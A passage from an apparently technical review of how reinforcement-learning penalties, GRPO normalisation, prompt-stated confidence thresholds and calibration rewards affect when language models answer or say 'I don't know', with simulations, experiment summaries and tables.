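where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that reflects the model's confidence in its answer. Training can adjust how φ is computed as well as c₀ and c₁. This model can represent a policy close to Chow's rule by giving easy questions a high logit and hard ones a low logit. But c₀ is common to all questions, and the quickest way to stop losing points is to lower it. The model would then have to raise the logit on the easy questions again, and by that time the gradient may be too weak.

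The weakness comes from the factor a(1 − a). The table gives the two forces that push the model back towards answering an easy question with s = 0.8, again with β = 0.05 and v₀ = 2.

| How often the model answers | Force from the reward | Force from the KL anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.072 | 0.019 |
| 1% | 0.0079 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

The first force fades because the model can learn that an answer is right only by sampling one, which was already known about policy gradients. The new observation is that when nearly all the model's replies are abstentions, the anchor's divergence depends mostly on how likely the starting model was to abstain, because it averages over the model's own replies. For a starting model that abstained 12% of the time, the divergence is at most log(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1, so at β = 0.05 even total abstention is penalised by only about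 0.11 points per question. The starting policy in the example loses 1.27 points per question, so total abstention scores much better on the training objective.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this kind of collapse:

1. Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average q is below the threshold t.
2. The questions share parameters, and the confidence signal behind the decision has a limited range.
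3. Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyse. Their proposed repair removes the third by having the model always answer and report a confidence during training, and applying the threshold only afterwards.

A developer who watches only the average reward could easily miss the problem, because the curve looks like steady improvement while the model answers less and less. The reward starts below zero and rises towards it, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to one over the training time.

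The collapse need not be permanent. The model still samples a few answers, and from these it slowly learns to tell easy questions from hard ones. Eventually its remaining answers earn enough reward to raise the answer rate again. But c₁ grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the time to recover grows exponentially with the gap c₁ must create between easy and hard questions.

In the simulations, half of the questions had q = 0.9 and half had q = 0.2. At λ = 4.5, the best policy with the clearest of three confidence signals would have answered 47% of them. After 10,000 steps, the trained policy's preferred action was to abstain on every question, whichever of the three signals it had. When the confidence signal had no upper limit, the policy recovered by about step 10,000 and reached the optimum. At λ = 1, the average q of 0.55 was above the threshold of 0.5, and no policy collapsed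 into always abstaining.

The choice of anchor also matters. Penalising changes to the parameters rescued the policy in the simulations with the two clearer signals, but not in the one with the weakest. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the starting model's replies instead of the current model's, would also keep the model answering sometimes, because that divergence grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero. In the example, it would hold the answer rate on hard questions at about 2%. An entropy bonus, which developers often add to keep outputs varied, helps little because its gradient fades in the same way as the KL anchor's.

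### How group normalisation removes the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem when it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight replies contains two abstentions, each with a reward of 0, and six errors, each with a reward of −λ. The average reward is −0.75λ and the standard deviation is about 0.433λ. Before the division, an abstention has an advantage of 0.75λ and an error has an advantage of −0.25λ. The division cancels λ, so the size of the penalty no longer affects either advantage.

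| λ | Abstention, before dividing | Error, before dividing | Abstention, after | Error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 6.75 | −2.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

He and colleagues prove that this happens in every group with exactly two different rewards. The advantages then depend only on how many replies earned each reward. If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the penalty can affect training only through groups that contain a right answer, an error and an abstention. With four right answers, two errors and two abstentions, for example, an abstention has a normalised advantage of −0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.15 at λ = 3. The penalty has the intended effect here, since two thirds of the attempts are right, which is above the threshold for λ = 1 and below the threshold for λ = 3.

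A group that contains only answers also gives no net push towards or away from answering, with or without the division. With three right answers and five errors at λ = 3, for example, the advantages before the division are 2.5 and −1.5. These favour right answers over wrong ones but sum to zero over the eight answers. A model that hardly ever abstains therefore gets almost no information about how much worse an error is than abstaining, however large λ is.

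He et al. counted how often each type of group occurred while training Qwen3-4B-Base with a penalty that changed from prompt to prompt. Groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer. Eventually, most groups had only one distinct reward, and most of the rest had two. With the division in place, the model abstained about equally often whether the prompt set the threshold at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem. Their own training method otherwise makes abstention vary with the threshold, but this variation disappeared when they added the division.

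Even without the division, the model barely distinguished the thresholds when the rewards throughout training were 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for an error. The gap between a right answer and an error is then 1 for every t, so groups containing only right answers and errors look the same at every threshold.

### An effective penalty of 1

With a fixed penalty, normalisation can also move the threshold. Suppose q is 0.6, λ is 3 and the model now answers so rarely that a group of eight contains at most one answer. If that answer is right, the rewards are 1 and seven zeros, and its normalised advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65. If it is wrong, the rewards are −3 and seven zeros, and its advantage is −2.65. On average, the answer has an advantage of

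0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65 = 0.53,

so training makes answering more likely, although it loses 0.6 points each time. Without the division, the two advantages are 0.875 and −2.625, and the average is −0.525, which correctly discourages answering.

The same cancellation occurs for any λ, so when answers are rare, GRPO trains the model as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold were one half. When groups are large and contain many answers, the division changes the speed of learning but not its direction. On questions with q between one half and t, training therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. Che and colleagues show that, with one parameter per question, the model settles at an answer rate on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. How often the model guesses on these questions then depends largely on G, which developers usually choose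 for computational reasons. A model that always gives its most likely reply would still abstain as long as the answer rate is below one half, so the extra errors appear mainly when the model samples its replies.

Normalisation doesn't prevent a collapse either, because questions with q below one half still push the model towards abstaining, and these can make up most of the training set.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO drops the division, while DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples new ones. The discarded groups had no effect on the model anyway, and Che and colleagues prove that filtering them out leaves the expected change per sampled reply exactly the same. A model that nearly always abstains therefore follows the same path towards abstention under DAPO, but with many more samples per step. At an answer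 rate of 0.1%, about 99% of groups of eight contain no answer, so each step uses about 125 times as many samples.

Experiments on other tasks confirm that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can change what a model learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for varied answers. With groups of four, training was calculated to settle at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A nine-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 0.695. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that earn a small extra reward for predictions. If every attempt in a group fails at the main task and the extra reward accounts for most of the remaining differences, the division cancels the extra reward's coefficient, so a small bonus produces full-sized advantages.

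Developers have had little reason to notice this problem with right-or-wrong grading. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that the division has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise. When He and colleagues trained on right-or-wrong rewards, accuracy was 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without it. Such rewards have only one gap, between 0 and 1, so the division has no differences in gap size to erase. The problem appears when a developer adds a penalty and keeps the same algorithm.

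### Experiments with language models

Che and colleagues tested for the collapse by training all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They built the training set to satisfy the first condition. The model's accuracy was between 15% and 35% for 80% of the questions, and at least 90% for the other 20%. The penalty was 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82. The first token of each reply had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for abstaining, so they could directly read the probability of answering. They used no group normalisation, so it cannot explain the results.

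In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94–97% of the time throughout when forced to answer. At each of several checkpoints, the researchers sampled 256 forced answers per question. For at least 432 of the 500 questions, they could conclude with 95% confidence that q was still above the threshold, so Chow's rule would have answered them.

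The researchers ran a control with the same questions, random numbers and KL anchor, but without the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check, in all three pairs of runs. The losses on hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering easy ones, as the account based on shared parameters predicts.

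The gradients also behaved as predicted. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was exactly 0, and the anchor's gradient on the decision had a size below 10⁻⁹. At the same step in the control run, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B started out more cautious. When allowed to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its answer probability stayed at about 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, it began to answer again. By the end, its median answer probability on the easy questions was 1.0 but the average was 0.65, so it was still abstaining on a sizeable share of them. The control run had reached 0.93 within ten steps. The timing of the 7B model's recovery is uncertain because there was only one run at this size, but it came long after most training runs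 would have ended; the logic-puzzle runs, for example, had 312 steps.

The evidence on normalisation is less direct. Che and colleagues trained only a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen model. When there was less than about one answer per group, training pushed the rule equally hard at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate below which this happened by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. They did not show a full language model moving to a threshold of one half. He and colleagues used full models, but showed only that the penalty stops mattering, not where the threshold ends up.

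### How far the result carries over

The training sets in these experiments were deliberately extreme. The average q, corrected for grading errors, was about 0.46, far below the threshold of 0.82. A developer could avoid the first condition by starting with a smaller penalty or by removing many of the hopeless questions, though removing them would mean the model sees fewer of the questions on which it most needs to abstain.

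The decision was also unusually simple, because the models had to make it with their first token. A chatbot can say that it doesn't know in many ways, and often does so after a long passage of reasoning. Che and colleagues acknowledge that abstentions in free text are untested. Both of their models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and their theorems don't cover ordinary language models, in which answers and abstentions share all their parameters. The collapse can evidently happen in such models, since the experiments use them, but the theory can't predict how often.

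TruthRL is an apparent counterexample, since it used the ternary reward with group normalisation and reduced errors without a collapse. Che and colleagues reply that its penalty was 1, which normalisation leaves unchanged, and that training data with retrieved documents may not satisfy the first condition. The published results are consistent with this explanation. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B with documents was right slightly more often than wrong, so at λ = 1 its answers already gained points on average.

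A rising reward, taken alone, could be a sign of a collapse in progress, even in a successful run. But collapse can't explain TruthRL's results, because that model still answered 76% of the questions. Coverage on questions the model is known to answer correctly is a much better test for collapse than the reward.

To estimate how common the problem might be, Che and colleagues used the first results of the AA-Omniscience test, in which at least 33 of the more than 36 models scored zero or below at λ = 1. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off, a negative score implies that training with that penalty would at first push it towards more abstention. Scores have since risen a lot, but a larger penalty can bring the problem back. At λ = 9, Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and 22% wrong, would score −130.

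### The logic puzzles at λ = 10 and λ = 20

The logic-puzzle runs of Mohamadi and colleagues can be used to test, on different data, whether the reward gradient fades. They had no KL anchor and did not divide by the standard deviation, so they cannot show what happens to the anchor or what normalisation does. Neither paper makes the comparison, so the conclusions here are inferred from the published figures.

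The first condition held at both penalties. The model trained without a penalty ended with about 84% accuracy, below the thresholds of 91% at λ = 10 and 95% at λ = 20. Under the theory, both runs could therefore collapse, and both did at first. The λ = 10 model later recovered on the easy puzzles, but the λ = 20 model never did.

That recovery was much faster than Qwen2.5-7B's escape, perhaps because the collapse was shallower. Even at its most cautious, the λ = 10 model still attempted about 3% of the easy puzzles, so about 22% of groups of eight would contain at least one answer. Each step used 256 puzzles, two thirds of them easy, so nearly 40 easy puzzles per step would have had an answer to learn from. At the answer rate of 0.00002 in the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, only about one group in 6,000 would contain an answer. The puzzle models also reasoned at length before deciding, which may have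 helped them tell which puzzles they could solve. And they were trained with AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a small gradient slows training less than it does with the theory's plain gradient steps.

The puzzle runs are weaker evidence that hard questions silence easy ones. Before training, about 25% of the replies to easy puzzles and 90% of those to hard ones ran into the length limit, and each such reply was penalised by 0.5λ. Even if every other attempt at an easy puzzle had been right, the average score of an attempt would have been

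0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5λ.

This is 0.125 at λ = 5, −0.5 at λ = 10 and −1.75 at λ = 20. At the two highest penalties, abstaining on easy puzzles was therefore the better choice at the start, regardless of what happened on the hard ones. Answering became the better choice once a model could finish its reasoning within the limit. The λ = 10 model still sampled enough answers to learn this, but the λ = 20 model apparently didn't. Repeating the λ = 20 run without reward signal from the hard puzzles would show whether those puzzles contributed to the collapse.

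## Whether one model can follow a threshold stated in its prompt

A model trained with one penalty applies one threshold, so it can score badly when the stakes change. The MATH models of Mohamadi and colleagues did so at penalties far from the ones they were trained with. Keeping a separate model for each penalty is expensive, and the stakes can change within one conversation, for example from a pub quiz question to the dose of a medicine. A single model that takes the threshold t from its prompt would be more practical.

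Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely give a confidence threshold. The threshold would more often come from a test or from the system prompt of a legal or medical product.

### What following a threshold requires

A model follows a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its own estimate of q is above t. Nobody can observe that estimate directly, but Moon derives two consequences that hold whether or not the estimates are accurate, as long as they don't change with t. Coverage never rises as t rises, and the model never answers a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. For example, a model that declines a question at t = 0.5 has an estimate of at most 0.5, so it must also decline at t = 0.9.

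The check on single questions detects failures that don't show up in coverage. Suppose a model answers questions 1–6 out of ten at t = 0.5 and questions 6–8 at t = 0.9. Coverage falls from 60% to 30%, as it should, but the model now answers questions 7 and 8, which it declined at the lower threshold.

A model can also pass both checks without following the threshold, either by abstaining on every question or by applying a cut-off of 0.8 whatever the prompt says. An experimenter therefore also needs to check the average score and, if some questions have a q between the two thresholds, whether coverage falls at the higher one. The average score equals coverage × (1 + λ) × (accuracy on answered questions − t). If it is negative, the model's answers are right less often than t requires, and it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

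Failing the check on single questions isn't conclusive either, because random variation can reverse a close decision and the threshold in the prompt might change the model's estimate.

### Frontier models respond, but not enough

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They stated in the prompt that abstaining would earn a fraction t of the mark for a correct answer, with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. With one exception, each increase in t made the models abstain more.

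The table shows their scores at the two highest thresholds, in points per hundred questions, as Moon reprints them. For comparison, it also shows scores for the same models' replies without any rule, calculated from their published results at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

| Model | λ = 3, no rule | λ = 3, rule stated | λ = 9, no rule | λ = 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −13 | −5 | about −180 | −150 |
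| GPT-5 | −83 | −31 | about −350 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | −92 | −17 | about −370 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −53 | −20 | about −230 | −101 |

Stating the rule helped every model at both penalties and usually removed more than half of the loss. But a model that always abstained would have scored 0 and beaten all four. At λ = 9, Gemini's score of −150 means it still got at least 17 of every hundred questions wrong, and Claude's score implies at least 11.

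The models were much better at following an instruction never to abstain than at following a particular threshold. Without a rule, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions and answered 16% correctly. When prompted to guess, it declined 1.5% and answered 22% correctly.

Part of the problem was that the models didn't use all the information they had about their own errors. Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. At λ = 1 this raised GPT-5's score from 18 to 30 points per hundred questions and Gemini's from 46 to 55, and it helped all four models at the higher penalties too. A model that already used all this information would have gained nothing from the extra step.

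Mohamadi and colleagues got a more negative result from 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MedQA and GPQA. The prompt allowed "I don't know", stated a penalty λ of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, and asked the model to maximise its expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and these rates hardly changed with the penalty. A model that is right on 89% of questions and wrong on 10% scores 79 points per hundred questions at λ = 1 and −161 at λ = 25.

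Stating payoffs in a prompt can work less well than simply asking the model to abstain when uncertain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, which makes the threshold 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence level and included some principles of honesty. On PopQA, the model answered 56% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right, for an average payoff of about 0.34, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining. When a prompt only told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions with 78% accuracy, which would earn about 0.45 under the same payoffs.

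The effect of the plain request depends on the model, so it isn't a general solution. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

### In small models, the wording outweighs the number

Moon ran the most detailed test, on 12 versions of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 from different stages of post-training. The prompts stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' words. Half of the prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

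| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase it. An experimenter who compared only a plain prompt with the full one could easily have concluded that the models were following the threshold.

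Without the line, many decisions also failed the check on single questions. Across five thresholds, models had at least one reversal on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released version of OLMo 3 had at least one on 40%. With the line, reversals were rare because the models declined nearly every question. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5, although it answered 32% of those correctly when the prompt forced it to answer. The checks alone can't rule out that it follows the threshold but puts q below one half on almost every question.

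Abstention had little room to rise above 93%. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 also added at most 3.4 points in four other open models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line.

Other changes to the prompt's wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 35% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and on 10% under another. They abstained on 55% when the prompt allowed "I don't know" but gave no threshold.

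A good score doesn't show that a model follows the threshold either. The larger OLMo 2 32B earned 33 points per hundred questions at t = 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining. But it abstained about as often at t = 0.5 (40% of questions) as at t = 0.9 (37%), so it scored well at t = 0.75 because its usual level of caution happened to suit that threshold.

### Supplying the probability of being correct

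A model might ignore t because it has no usable estimate of q to compare with it. Moon tested this by putting the estimate in the prompt, so that the model only had to compare two numbers. For each of 50 questions, the prompt included the model's earlier answer, the probability that it was correct (between 20% and 95%), the scoring rule, and a request to either give that answer or abstain.

If the stated probability is 80%, the rule is to answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. At 95% or 40%, the right decision is the same at both thresholds. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 in cases where the right decision changes, and subtracted the fall in cases where it stays the same. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

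OLMo 3 followed the threshold best. It switched to answering when the probability stated in the prompt reached 0.55 at a threshold of t = 0.5, 0.64 at t = 0.75 and 0.68 at t = 0.9. The switching point rose with the threshold, but by only 0.13 when it should have risen by 0.40. The results for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 are harder to interpret because their decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt.

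When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a real question present. But when they had to decide about their own answers without being given a probability, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention by only about three points. A model that can compare two numbers can therefore still fail to apply a threshold to its own knowledge.

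### Why the results differ

The size and training of the models explain much of the difference between the small open models and the four frontier models in the February study. Moon used the same wording on 200 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Abstention in the four released models changed by −3 to +1.5 points from t = 0.75 to t = 0.9, so neither the wording nor the type of question can explain why the frontier models responded to the threshold.

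The contrast between the two frontier studies is harder to explain. The questions may be part of the reason. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and without a rule the four models got 28% to 47% of them wrong. Exam questions offer options or can be worked out by calculation, so a model nearly always has an answer to give. The models also differ in age. Announcing a penalty for errors instead of a reward for abstaining probably isn't the reason, since Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both in a small comparison. The models that now lead AA-Omniscience are newer than any in these two studies and may do better.

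### Early attempts to train the response

The obvious remedy is to vary t during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drawing t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question and stating it in the prompt. They used the ternary reward, with the penalty set to match each t.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with GRPO and tested it on AIME. Its abstention and error rates hardly changed with the threshold t stated in the prompt. The model abstained too much even at t = 0, where it should answer everything, and often did worse there than a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. They concluded that random thresholds make the optimisation too noisy for a coherent strategy to emerge. They show only the first 60 training steps, but He and colleagues repeated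 the method for nearly 600 steps and got the same result.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained one Qwen3.5-4B model on MATH with a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 drawn at random and stated in the prompt. Abstention rose with each increase in the stated penalty, but only weakly, and the model did not match the copies each trained at a single penalty.

One reason may be that a model gains little reward by learning to read the penalty. Based on the published scores of those copies, a system that could switch to the best copy for each of the five penalties would average 0.685 points per problem. The copy trained at λ = 2 averages 0.654 over the same penalties. A model that ignores the prompt and settles on a moderate threshold therefore loses only about three points per hundred problems.

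Moon applied supervised fine-tuning to the released OLMo 3 7B, using 2,276 trivia questions that each appeared with a stated threshold t of 0.5 and again with a t of 0.9. The target was the model's own answer if a separate estimate of q was above t, and "I don't know" otherwise.

The trained model answered 31% of test questions at t = 0.5 and none at t = 0.9, as intended. At thresholds not used in training, it answered 4% at t = 0.6 and 1% at t = 0.75, but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more than at t = 0.5. At t = 0.9, the target was an answer for only 3% of the training questions, so the model may have learned two unrelated policies, a cautious one for t = 0.5 and one that always abstains for t = 0.9.

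A second version, trained at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did better. Its coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 54% at 0.4, 27% at 0.5, 19% at 0.6 and 5% at 0.75. Reversals occurred on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. Among the thresholds not used in training, it beat always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6 but not at 0.75.

Both versions lost this behaviour when the prompt changed slightly. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question at t = 0.75 raised the first version's coverage from 1% to about 94% and the second's from 6% to 93%. The same sentence had raised the original model's coverage from 38% to 97%, so training had not fixed an existing weakness. The behaviour also did not carry over to another way of stating the rule. When the prompt gave penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points, the first version answered 32% to 42% of the questions and did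 not answer fewer as the penalty rose.

The same recipe with two thresholds raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at the unseen t = 0.75 from −5 to 9 points per hundred questions, so these failures don't show that fine-tuning can't work. This was a single run on 500 questions. Answers made up 29% of its training targets at t = 0.9, which gave it more examples of answering at a strict threshold than the failed runs had.

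### Three changes that made the threshold matter

In October 2026, He and colleagues presented RLEC, a method they described as the first to successfully train a single language model to follow stated thresholds. RLEC makes three changes to the setup of Wu and colleagues.

It drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which had removed the size of the penalty from most of the training signal. Without that division, a few questions with t near 1 can dominate an update, because the penalty t/(1 − t) has no upper limit and its average is infinite when t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. RLEC draws t only up to 0.9, which lowers the average penalty to about 1.6, but the largest penalty is still 9.

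The second change multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, where the developer chooses b. This leaves the best policy unchanged. The table gives the rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

| b | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / −0.11 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.32 / −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.9 / −0.1 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

At b = 0, errors at a high threshold produce very large updates. These teach the model to distinguish thresholds but make training unstable. With b fixed at 1, training is stable, but the model can barely distinguish thresholds, as the previous section explained. So the third change is to raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

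He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA, a reading task in which some necessary paragraphs may be missing. With b fixed at 0, abstention rates at different thresholds diverged early but fluctuated sharply. With b = 0.5, they diverged only after about 400 steps. With the rising schedule, the abstention rate at t = 0.9 diverged from the rates at lower thresholds around the middle of training and remained separate.

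The ablations support the first change much more clearly than the schedule. Averaged over ten thresholds and eight equally weighted test sets, the runs with b fixed at 0 and 0.5 score 16.1 and 16.5 points per hundred questions, and the scheduled run scores 15.3. He and colleagues prefer the schedule because it better preserves the model's ability to answer. When the models had to answer every AIME problem, the scheduled run got 19.8% right, compared with about 16% for either fixed value. They trained each setting only once, so any of these differences could be chance.

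### Testing the claim of success

RLEC does make a model respond to the stated threshold. Across the eight test sets combined, as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Per hundred questions, the higher threshold removes about 14 right answers and 16 wrong ones. But 81% accuracy is still below the 90% threshold. At λ = 9, the remaining 41 right and 10 wrong answers score almost 50 points less than always abstaining.

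The best evidence comes from AIME, where He and colleagues varied the threshold in steps of 0.01 and sampled 1,024 replies per problem at each step. The model abstained steadily more often as the threshold increased, and its accuracy generally met or exceeded the threshold. At low thresholds, abstaining removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. The trend continued up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training.

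The results for the 30B model vary widely between test sets. In the table, the shortfall is how many percentage points accuracy on answered questions fell below the stated threshold, t. It is averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9 and counted as zero where the model met the threshold. The scores are points per hundred questions, averaged over the same thresholds, with 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer. The last column is for a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

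| Test set | Right when it must answer | Shortfall | Score, RLEC | Score, right-or-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 0.0 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| MATH-500 | 78.6% | 0.3 | 35.3 | 32.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.3% | 0.0 | 9.1 | −16.9 |
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 0.9 | 25.8 | 22.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 76.7% | 0.2 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| GPQA | 47.1% | 7.2 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 20.9 | −1.5 | −19.8 |
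| SimpleQA-Verified | 8.3% | 36.8 | −13.2 | −30.9 |

GSM8K is a weak test of whether a model follows thresholds, because a model that is right 95% of the time meets every threshold up to 0.9 by answering everything. RLEC succeeds most clearly on AIME, where it has no shortfall, compared with 22.1 points for right-or-wrong training. The gains on MMLU-Pro and GPQA are also encouraging, because the training data contained no science exams.

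On AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified, always abstaining would have scored higher. A version of the 30B model allowed to reason for longer averaged +0.3 on AA-Omniscience, but that average includes t = 0, where abstaining earns nothing and the model answered 20% of the questions correctly. Over the nine thresholds above zero, its average works out to about −2. The 4B model scored below zero on both test sets and on GPQA.

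Averaging over thresholds can also make a model that ignores them look better than it is. For example, the 4B model trained with b fixed at 1 had an average shortfall of 10.9 points when each test set counted equally, slightly less than the scheduled version's 11.4.

The published RLEC results are rates for whole test sets, so they don't show whether the model answers some questions at a high threshold that it declines at a lower one. They also don't show whether the model would follow a threshold worded differently, because the prompt stated it in the same words during training and testing. Different wording could matter, since a single added sentence undid the fine-tuning of OLMo 3.

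The failure on SimpleQA-Verified differs from the earlier ones. RLEC cut the losses there by more than half compared with right-or-wrong training, because the model answered far fewer questions. But the shortfall only fell from 37.2 to 36.8 points. The answers the model still gave were hardly more accurate than before, so it had not learned to tell which obscure facts it knew.

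## Training a confidence estimate and applying the threshold outside the model

RLEC trains a model both to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and to compare that estimate with the threshold t in the prompt. A developer can instead train only the estimate. The model then always answers and gives a probability p that the answer is correct. A separate step, which can be one line of code, shows the answer if p is above t and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know".

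The threshold isn't used to compute p, so the system always passes Moon's two checks for following a threshold. The model also never chooses to abstain during training, so it can't collapse into always abstaining. And the developer can change t at any time without retraining. But good decisions depend on training p to be close to q, the true probability of being right.

### Scores that are highest for the true probability

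A proper scoring rule is a score for a stated probability whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best-known example is the Brier loss, (p − y)², where lower is better. Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. If q is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24 and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. Not every plausible loss has this property. With the loss |p − y|, the best report would be 100% whenever q is above one half.

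The Brier loss has a direct link to Chow's rule. Take the scale on which a right answer scores 1 − t, an abstention 0 and an error −t. A system that answers whenever p exceeds t scores y − t at every threshold below p and 0 at every threshold above it. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is the integral of y − t from 0 to p, which is py − p²/2. Doubling this gives

2py − p² = y − (p − y)²,

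because y² = y. The right-hand side is correctness minus the Brier loss. Wu and colleagues derived this reward by averaging over thresholds, and He and colleagues prove the same identity on the scale used here. At p = 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

The expected reward is q² − (p − q)², so stating p instead of q reduces it by (p − q)². This is twice the total loss, across all thresholds, from the resulting wrong decisions. If q is 0.6 and the model states 0.9, the system wrongly answers at every threshold t between 0.6 and 0.9 and loses t − 0.6 at each. Integrating those losses over t gives 0.045, which is half of 0.3².

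The identity gives every threshold the same weight. Other weightings produce other proper scoring rules. Wu and colleagues also tried one that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a logarithmic reward. The scale also matters. If an error scores −λ instead of −t, the average score is p for a right answer and p + log(1 − p) for a wrong one. At p = 0.99, a wrong answer then loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier version, while a right answer earns about 1 under both.

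### RLCR: correctness minus the Brier loss

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on this reward and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, answers, analyses what could be wrong with the answer, and then writes a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without the KL anchor or division by the standard deviation.

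One training set was the version of HotpotQA used in the RLEC experiments, with some paragraphs missing. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards, and with a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The other sets are six tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

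| Method | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Other sets: right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
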